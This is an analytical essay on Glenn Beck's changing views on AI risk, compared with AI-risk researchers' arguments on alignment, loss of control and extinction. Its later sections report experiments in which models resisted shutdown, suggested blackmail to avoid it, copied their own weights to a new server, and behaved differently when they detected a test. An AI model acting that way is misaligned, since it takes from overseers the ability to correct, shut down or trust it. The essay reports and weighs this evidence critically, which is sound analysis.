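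This is the best answer Beck has heard to the fear that drives the race, and it lets him be a hawk on China and still want a ban. It depends on both governments believing that superintelligence can't be controlled, because a leader who expects to control it has a strong reason to build it first. Dastin reports that many people in the technology industry and the American government think worries about superintelligence are unwarranted, whereas nobody in the Cold War doubted what a hydrogen bomb would do.

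The Cold War comparison is also flawed because the two superpowers refrained from using their weapons but still built tens of thousands of them, and with superintelligence the dangerous part is building it. Treaties that limited the weapons themselves would be a closer precedent, but they relied on inspections, which Tegmark didn't discuss with Beck.

Tegmark also said that less than 5 per cent of Americans want a race to superintelligence. Futurism's *Steves Unite* describes the 5 per cent in FLI's poll as those who favour fast, unregulated development of advanced AI. A more useful figure is the roughly 64 per cent who thought nobody should build superintelligence until it is proven safe or controllable, which is close to what the statement asks for.

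Beck ended by saying that people needn't fear AI as long as they remember it is a tool and they are its master. But if it becomes "general intelligence or super intelligence, you're a slave to it", he said, and "it has to stop". That goes further than the statement, which doesn't mention AGI, and it contradicts his article from earlier in the year, where he wanted America to master AGI.

### No rights for machines

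Two months later, Beck published his own remedy, a proposed constitutional amendment called the "Prohibition on Artificial Personhood". The text appears in Blaze Media's *18 months to dystopia* (2025), dated December 29. The amendment would bar any AI from being a person under American law, however capable it became. An AI could have no civil rights or constitutional protections, and could not sue or be sued. Congress and the states would share the power to enforce this. A final clause protects the use of AI in commerce, science, education, defence and other lawful work.

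His reason was that companies and their AIs would soon campaign for AI rights, because "if it has civil rights, no one can shut it down". He said an AI with rights could also vote. The claim about shutdown is too strong, since courts can dissolve corporations even though they are legal persons. But the amendment would stop an AI's lawyers from using such rights to ask a judge to delay a shutdown, and a delay might matter a great deal in an emergency.

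The amendment would do little else about loss of control. An AI that had escaped its makers could keep running without a court's permission, and the last clause would let companies go on building more powerful systems. Corporations would keep their rights, so an AI that in practice ran a company could own property and go to court in the company's name. Amendments are also very hard to pass, because two-thirds of both houses of Congress normally have to propose one and three-quarters of the states have to ratify it.

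On February 6, 2026, in The Glenn Beck Program's *Best of the Program* (2026), Beck said, "If we're creating something that can have consciousness, then we would become slave owners." His guest, Harlan Stewart, guessed that today's systems aren't conscious but said nobody really knows how to tell. Beck's amendment would deny rights to any machine "regardless of its capabilities or autonomy", so if a machine were conscious, the Constitution would protect the slavery he was worried about.

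In March 2026 Beck signed a second FLI document, the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Its 33 principles include no AI personhood, labels that tell people when they are dealing with a bot, and criminal liability for executives over some of the worst harms, according to Future of Life Institute's *Statement of Shared Principles on AI*. AI Productivity's *Pro-Human AI Declaration Unites Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Against AI Monopolies*, which names Beck among the signatories, also lists a ban on superintelligence until there is a consensus on safety, and compulsory shutdown mechanisms for advanced AI. Such mechanisms would help with a system that doesn't stop when told to, but not if people are afraid to use them. Signatories accept only "the spirit" of the principles, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, so Beck's signature doesn't prove that he supports criminal liability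 for executives.

Beck clearly doesn't want the government to own AI companies. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take a 50% stake in each of the largest ones, with voting shares and board seats, and hold the stakes in a public fund. Beck agreed with Sanders that the companies had built their systems "on your back". But he begged listeners, in Blaze Media's *Bernie Sanders drops radical new AI plan* (2026), not to let the government "get deeper in bed with these AI companies". This is consistent with supporting a ban, because a government that owned half of OpenAI would profit from the technology it was supposed to restrain. Still, any ban needs officials with the power to inspect and close data centres, and Beck trusts officials very little.

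### A tool of his own

Beck is also building AI. In the February 6 broadcast he promoted George AI, a tutor that he said was about a year from completion and cost him "six figures every single month". It would write lessons on the American founding, question children about them and revise the next lesson if they hadn't understood. He asked listeners to help pay for it by joining his membership service, the Torch, at $10 a month. He also has Glenn AI, which draws on his statements from the past 30 years and had just written a monologue for him.

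A history tutor is far short of superintelligence, so George AI doesn't break the prohibition he signed. His account of why people can trust it is more doubtful. He said it is "only based on the founders" and can't draw on anything else, unlike ChatGPT, which has everything in it. But he also promised that it would speak any language in the world, which it couldn't learn from the founders' papers alone. It probably runs on a general language model that is restricted to those papers when it looks for answers. That would limit which documents it uses, but it wouldn't make the underlying model easier to understand. Beck also has a commercial reason to tell his audience that other companies' AI is untrustworthy.

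The venture fits awkwardly with the warning he had given four days earlier. In The Glenn Beck Program's *Best of the Program* (2026) for February 2, he said the greatest danger for now was that people would "fall asleep first" and hand over their judgement because it was convenient. He was talking about AI agents, which carry out tasks for people without waiting for each instruction. Many listeners were alarmed by Moltbook, a site where such agents post messages to one another, some about freedom and awakening. Beck reassured them that the agents had learned those words from human writing, and said that "language is the cheapest thing that intelligence can fake".

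He used himself as an example. Fifteen years earlier he had told people never to let a device scan their faces, but he gave in because he was sick of typing passwords. His story explains how people come to depend on machines more persuasively than anything in the 2025 broadcast about unplugging them. It also counts against his repeated assurance that a tool is safe with a master who uses it well, since he knew the risk and accepted it anyway.

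"I am so torn on AI," Beck told Stewart. He called it the greatest tool ever invented but said it "might actually turn out to make us the tool". On February 11, in The Glenn Beck Program's *Best of the Program* (2026), he repeated a warning that AI was already helping to build its successors, then compared it to the internet, which is good "if you choose to use it correctly". He could reconcile these views by supporting the use of AI that people can control and a ban on the kind they can't. That is roughly Tegmark's position, and Beck came close to it in October 2025 but hasn't kept to it.

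### Past the point of return

By May 2026 he thought control was impossible. "Everything we would do is a baby gate," he told a fellow host, Allie Beth Stuckey, in Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck* (2026). If he is right, scientists could never honestly agree that superintelligence is controllable, so the ban he had endorsed would be permanent. He also said that an unnamed source in the technology world expected governments to forbid superintelligence eventually, and thought Russia or China might kill people who insisted on building it.

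In late July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that humanity was "in the singularity", and thought it would be wonderful. Beck accepted the claim but drew the opposite conclusion. In Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck’s URGENT warning* (2026), from August 4, he explains the singularity as the point where a black hole's gravity has caught you and "you cannot reverse the engines". (Physicists call that boundary the event horizon; the singularity is at the centre.) "We are there," he said. In February he had thought it was still "a ways away", and in an earlier broadcast, Blaze Media's *Elon Musk’s AI 'singularity' WARNING explained*, he had given Musk's definition, the point where AI surpasses human intelligence. Altman's remark is poor evidence that anyone has passed that point, and Beck had little reason to trust him on it, since he says Altman believes he is creating God.

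He now wanted to "make sure that China doesn't control" the outcome, because China would use AI for surveillance. He also wanted towns to refuse new data centres, or to accept them only if the company agreed to something like an end to property tax or paying 20 per cent of everybody's electricity bills.

Neither demand is a ban. If nobody can stop AI development, it is too late for one, but if towns can still refuse data centres, people can still hold it back. The bargain he recommends would let data centres be built in exchange for cheaper electricity, which would benefit a town but wouldn't make the AI inside them safer. Keeping China's dictatorship from using AI to watch people is a sensible aim, but it assumes that whoever has the technology will control it, and in May he had said that nobody could control superintelligence. Tegmark's distinction between two races would make these positions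 consistent if America competed only over controllable AI, but someone who thinks superintelligence has become inevitable can't count on that.

A month later Sanders introduced a bill to stop superintelligence. In *Can this new Bernie Sanders bill stop 'superintelligence'?*, Chapados (2026) told Blaze Media's readers that the bill might please AI's critics but could turn out to be "a classic case of bloated leftism". It is unclear whether Beck agrees, although the bill has the same aim as the statement he signed.

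## How close is his case to that of AI-risk researchers?

Beck's conclusion is now close to that of the researchers *Cowards* cited in 2012. They think machines smarter than people could escape human control and kill everyone, so nobody should build them yet. His reasons only partly overlap with theirs. He usually replaces the technical problem at the centre of their argument with a moral one, which affects what he thinks would help.

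### The researchers' argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out an early version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), one of the papers *Cowards* cited. MIRI, the institute he co-founded, gives a current version in *The Problem*. He and his colleague Nate Soares also wrote a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The argument has five steps.

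The researchers' case starts from the claim that AI can surpass people. MIRI points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that adding chips to a computer is easier than evolving a bigger brain that still fits through the birth canal. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Go is an easy case, because its rules never change and a program gets immediate feedback on whether it has won.

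The next claim is that AI can speed up AI research. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, trace this idea to I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1965. MIRI adds that engineers can redesign software quickly, even after its release. Neither point shows how large each gain would be, and Barrat's story didn't show this either. But the rest of the argument requires only that AI become very capable before anyone has worked out how to direct it, with or without an intelligence explosion.

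The central step in the argument is that nobody can yet reliably give an AI the goals they intend. Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting it until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing goals into it, and they can check the behaviour much more easily than whatever produces it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Its training score had been the same as if it had learned to pursue the coin.

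The fourth claim is that most goals give a capable AI reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown. MIRI uses the chess program Stockfish to show that a system can pursue a goal relentlessly without desires or feelings. An AI that had to move a ball up a hill would treat a person in its way much as it would treat a wall, and would treat being switched off as another obstacle. Stockfish does not resist being shut down, however, because it plans only chess moves. The argument applies only to systems that plan over long periods in the real world, which MIRI expects companies to build because such planning is so useful.

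People may therefore lose control of AI, which Bengio and colleagues describe as AI operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". They say this would require an AI that can undermine control and tends to do so, in a setting that gives it the opportunity. The setting depends largely on people, who decide whether an AI may run code, move money or work inside a power grid.

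### What Beck says at each step

Beck has stated or read out all five steps over the years, but seldom together.

| Step | Beck's version |
|---|---|
| AI can surpass people | He says this often. In mid-2025 he also used Go as evidence, calling a famous 2016 move by an AI "alien genius" on The Glenn Beck Program. |
| AI can speed up AI research | He described code rewriting itself in the same broadcast and told listeners the term, recursive self-improvement. |
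| Nobody can reliably give AI the goals they intend | He came close in 2023, with an AI that kills everyone to protect the planet. More often he says that people have lost the morals they would need to teach it. |
| Most goals give AI reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown | He mostly relays other people. He read out Barrat's version in 2018 and, in a 2024 article for TheBlaze, reported Hinton's fear that AI could "develop a sub-goal of getting control". |
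| People may lose control | He says this often, but gives several different causes. |

One of those causes lies outside the five steps. In 2025 Beck argued that people would be afraid to unplug an AI that ran factories or defence systems. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they no longer direct events. They distinguish it from active loss of control, in which the system itself undermines human control. Beck's most convincing argument is therefore one that researchers take seriously, though most warnings of extinction rest on a different one.

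### No rebellion needed

AI-risk researchers worry about AI that would kill people without hating them. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Beck knew this argument by 2018, but in 2025 he was talking about AI rebelling.

Beck's worry about morals has a counterpart in the research. MIRI divides alignment into outer alignment, which is choosing the right goal, and inner alignment, which is getting any particular goal into the system at all. Beck's 2017 question about how a society that can't agree on right and wrong could teach a machine is about outer alignment, as is his example of the AI that protects the planet too literally. MIRI thinks inner alignment is the more fundamental problem. It believes developers are so far from solving it that they couldn't even cause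 a "be careful what you wish for" disaster, because the machine wouldn't be trying to grant the wish.

Moral renewal doesn't help with inner alignment. The coin-collecting agent would still walk to the wrong place even if the people training it were morally perfect. Beck is asking a good question about a later stage of the problem. It would become urgent if engineers solved inner alignment, because somebody would then have to decide what goals the machine should have.

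The two accounts also differ on what should reassure people. Someone who fears that AI will rebel will feel safer if it is polite and obedient. MIRI warns that an AI can act docile when that is convenient without actually being docile. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. Beck trusts his own George AI because it draws on the American founders, but good teaching material doesn't guarantee a system with good goals, just as putting the coin in the right place didn't guarantee an agent that pursued it.

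### Escape and tyranny

Much of the time Beck instead fears that people will use AI to control other people. In June 2026, according to Blaze Media, he said that developers had spent years using Google's data to "map" human brains and learn how to manipulate them, and that this would cause "the death of free will". He feared what a government would do with that power. In August he moved straight from the point of no return to Chinese surveillance, as if the second followed from the first.

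Researchers also worry about this, but they usually keep it separate from loss of control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists AI-enabled autocracies among the great challenges that fast technological progress could bring, alongside new weapons of mass destruction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) likewise distinguishes people weaponizing AI from people losing control of it.

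The distinction matters because a remedy for one danger can make the other worse. If engineers solved alignment, AI would do what its owners wanted. That would largely remove the danger of escape, but a dictator's AI would obey the dictator. If governments broke up the big AI companies and everyone could download the best models, it would be harder for any one group to rule through AI. But something could go wrong in more places, and as Bengio and colleagues point out, developers can't recall a model once they have released it for download. Beck's calls for decentralization and open programming make sense against tyranny but could make an escape more likely, and beating China to superintelligence has the same drawback.

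He has noticed the conflict at least once. "To stop 1984, we may have to build 1984," he said on The Glenn Beck Program in mid-2025, meaning that telling people from bots online might require everyone to prove who they are. The ban he endorsed raises the same problem, since officials who can find and close any secret AI project would also have a powerful means of surveillance. That doesn't make a ban wrong, but someone with Beck's fears would want it to limit the inspectors' powers, and he hasn't proposed any limits.

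### The tests

In the same broadcast Beck cited the research group Palisade, which found that OpenAI's o3 model had sometimes prevented its own shutdown in experiments. That result can't show how often this would happen in ordinary use or that the model wanted to survive. In another well-known experiment, Anthropic found that a chatbot might suggest blackmail to avoid being shut down. This can't show how likely a model is to blackmail anyone outside a test.

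Beck took the shutdown result as a sign that AI had learned disobedience from people. A more mundane explanation is that the AI disobeyed because shutdown would have interrupted its task, which would support the researchers' argument better than his. Palisade's founder, Jeffrey Ladish, left Anthropic to study how AI can evade human control, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Searching for a failure is a good way to show that it is possible, but a much weaker way to learn how common it is.

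Some campaigners exaggerate too. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience that his video on the blackmail experiment had flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper. The video then drew 10 million views.

### The refrigerator

Beck's 2024 claim that only a solar flare could stop AI depended on an odd idea about hardware. He wrote in TheBlaze that people would have to destroy every silicon chip on Earth, because if a single refrigerator in Malaysia survived, "AI would be in that refrigerator" and would spread round the world again once the power came back.

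A large language model consists mainly of numbers called weights. Kimi K2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has about a trillion. Heavily compressed to half a byte each, they take up 500 gigabytes. The chip that controls an ordinary refrigerator has a few megabytes of memory at most. At four megabytes each, storing one copy of the model would take 125,000 refrigerators. A smart refrigerator with a screen might have four gigabytes, so 125 of those could store it, but they would still need fast connections between them to run the model at a useful speed.

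A much smaller model would fit in one smart refrigerator but would be much less capable. The refrigerator could instead hold a short program that fetches the full model later, but in Beck's story every other chip is gone, so there would be nothing to fetch and no network to spread over.

Researchers worry that an AI could copy itself to data centres, which already have the memory and connections it would need. An AI that had put its weights on servers in several countries would survive the closure of any one of them. Bengio and colleagues found that models couldn't yet do this reliably, partly because they failed the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. But in at least one laboratory study, a model given the opportunity copied what it had been told were its own weights to a new server. That evidence dates from before December 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. An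 escaped copy would still need a lot of electricity and somebody's hardware, which investigators could look for. Nobody would have to destroy refrigerators to stop it, but it would be hard to get governments and companies in many countries to search quickly.

### The dates

In early 2025, Beck's guest Jeff Brown, a technology analyst, predicted in The Glenn Beck Program's *Is This The Future of "AI Agents" in 2025?* that AGI would arrive in 2026. He recalled that experts in 2019 had been talking about 2035 or 2040, while he had said 2028 at the latest. Beck also credited him with predicting a couple of years earlier that people would be using AI agents by the end of 2025, which turned out to be right.

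With less than a month of 2026 left, the AGI forecast looks wrong if AGI means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents still failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress, although the length of task they could manage had been doubling about every seven months. But that evidence is now old, and in September Altman told Axios that models were becoming "superhuman in many of their capabilities". Brown may still prove closer than the experts he disagreed with.

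Beck's own forecast is harder to judge. Around the start of June 2025 he said that machines improving themselves "without us" were "six months to a year away, maximum", which put his deadline in June 2026. Three months after that, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that AI had become far better over the past year at speeding up AI research. But it described a "nightmare scenario" that researchers fear, in which AI would improve itself faster than people can understand.

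Bengio and colleagues were much less definite about the timing than Beck. They thought AI might begin to speed up AI research before 2030 and dramatically accelerate progress, but they found it just as conceivable that progress would slow down or continue at its current rate.

Beck seems to have been wrong that machines would be improving themselves without people by June 2026, but right that AI would soon be helping to build its successors faster.

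His statements about the point of no return are useless as forecasts. He said in the early 2025 interview with Brown that humanity was "at the event horizon" and couldn't turn around, then announced the same thing about a year and a half later, in August 2026.

### How likely is extinction?

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90 per cent unless governments intervene aggressively. Few researchers go that high. According to Axios, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the chance was over 10 per cent within a decade and that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton, whose figures Beck relied on, told CNN that anyone giving such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

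The doubters have serious reasons. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species, and say the forecasts overestimate the technology and underestimate how complicated the real world is. Bengio and colleagues describe two other reasons for doubt, that AI will never have the necessary abilities and that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviewed the evidence in October 2026 and found only "weak plausibility" for loss of control, but recommended that governments keep watching for the abilities that would make it possible.

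The argument that AI lacks the necessary abilities has weakened. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that agents could reliably finish some tasks that take a programmer half an hour, and by September Axios was describing "breathtaking leaps" in autonomy within a year. Monitoring remains a good answer only if models behave the same way when there is no sign that anyone is checking.

A stronger objection is that people are numerous, adaptable and spread over the whole planet, so even a capable enemy would find it extremely difficult to kill everyone. This counts against extinction much more than against loss of control. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, had long expected AI to develop gradually and become safe. He now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human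 extinction warning* (2026). He said that "most people could die", which would be terrible but would not be extinction.

Beck's question from 2024, whether even a 1 per cent chance is acceptable, is reasonable under nearly all of these differing views. He later said that humanity has passed the point of no return and that every safeguard is a baby gate. Those claims are harder to support, because they express more certainty than Hubinger or Christiano does, and both are still working on the problem.

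### What campaigners make of him

In 2012 some LessWrong readers feared that Beck's interest would make AI risk a partisan subject. The Future of Life Institute now presents him as proof that the subject is not partisan. Its head of communications, Ben Cumming, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that no other issue had Beck and Sanders, or Bannon and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, "fighting for the same thing". All four had endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

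"The same thing" overstates the agreement, since Beck was soon begging his listeners to reject Sanders's plan for public ownership. The newspaper also cautions that the movement's new allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears. That caution applies less to Beck, who was already talking in 2018 about the end of humans, than to someone who signed because of jobs or chatbots.

Beck may be useful to campaigners partly because he discusses electricity bills and extinction in the same programme, so he can reach people who would never look for a talk on alignment. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans working on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its possible worries about AI, below job losses and harm to relationships. But mixing these subjects may also leave his audience thinking that a good deal on electricity, or an American victory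 over China, would make superintelligence safe.

Ladish advises campaigners to avoid jargon such as "recursive self-improvement" because ordinary people won't understand it, but Beck has been explaining that term to a radio audience since at least 2025.
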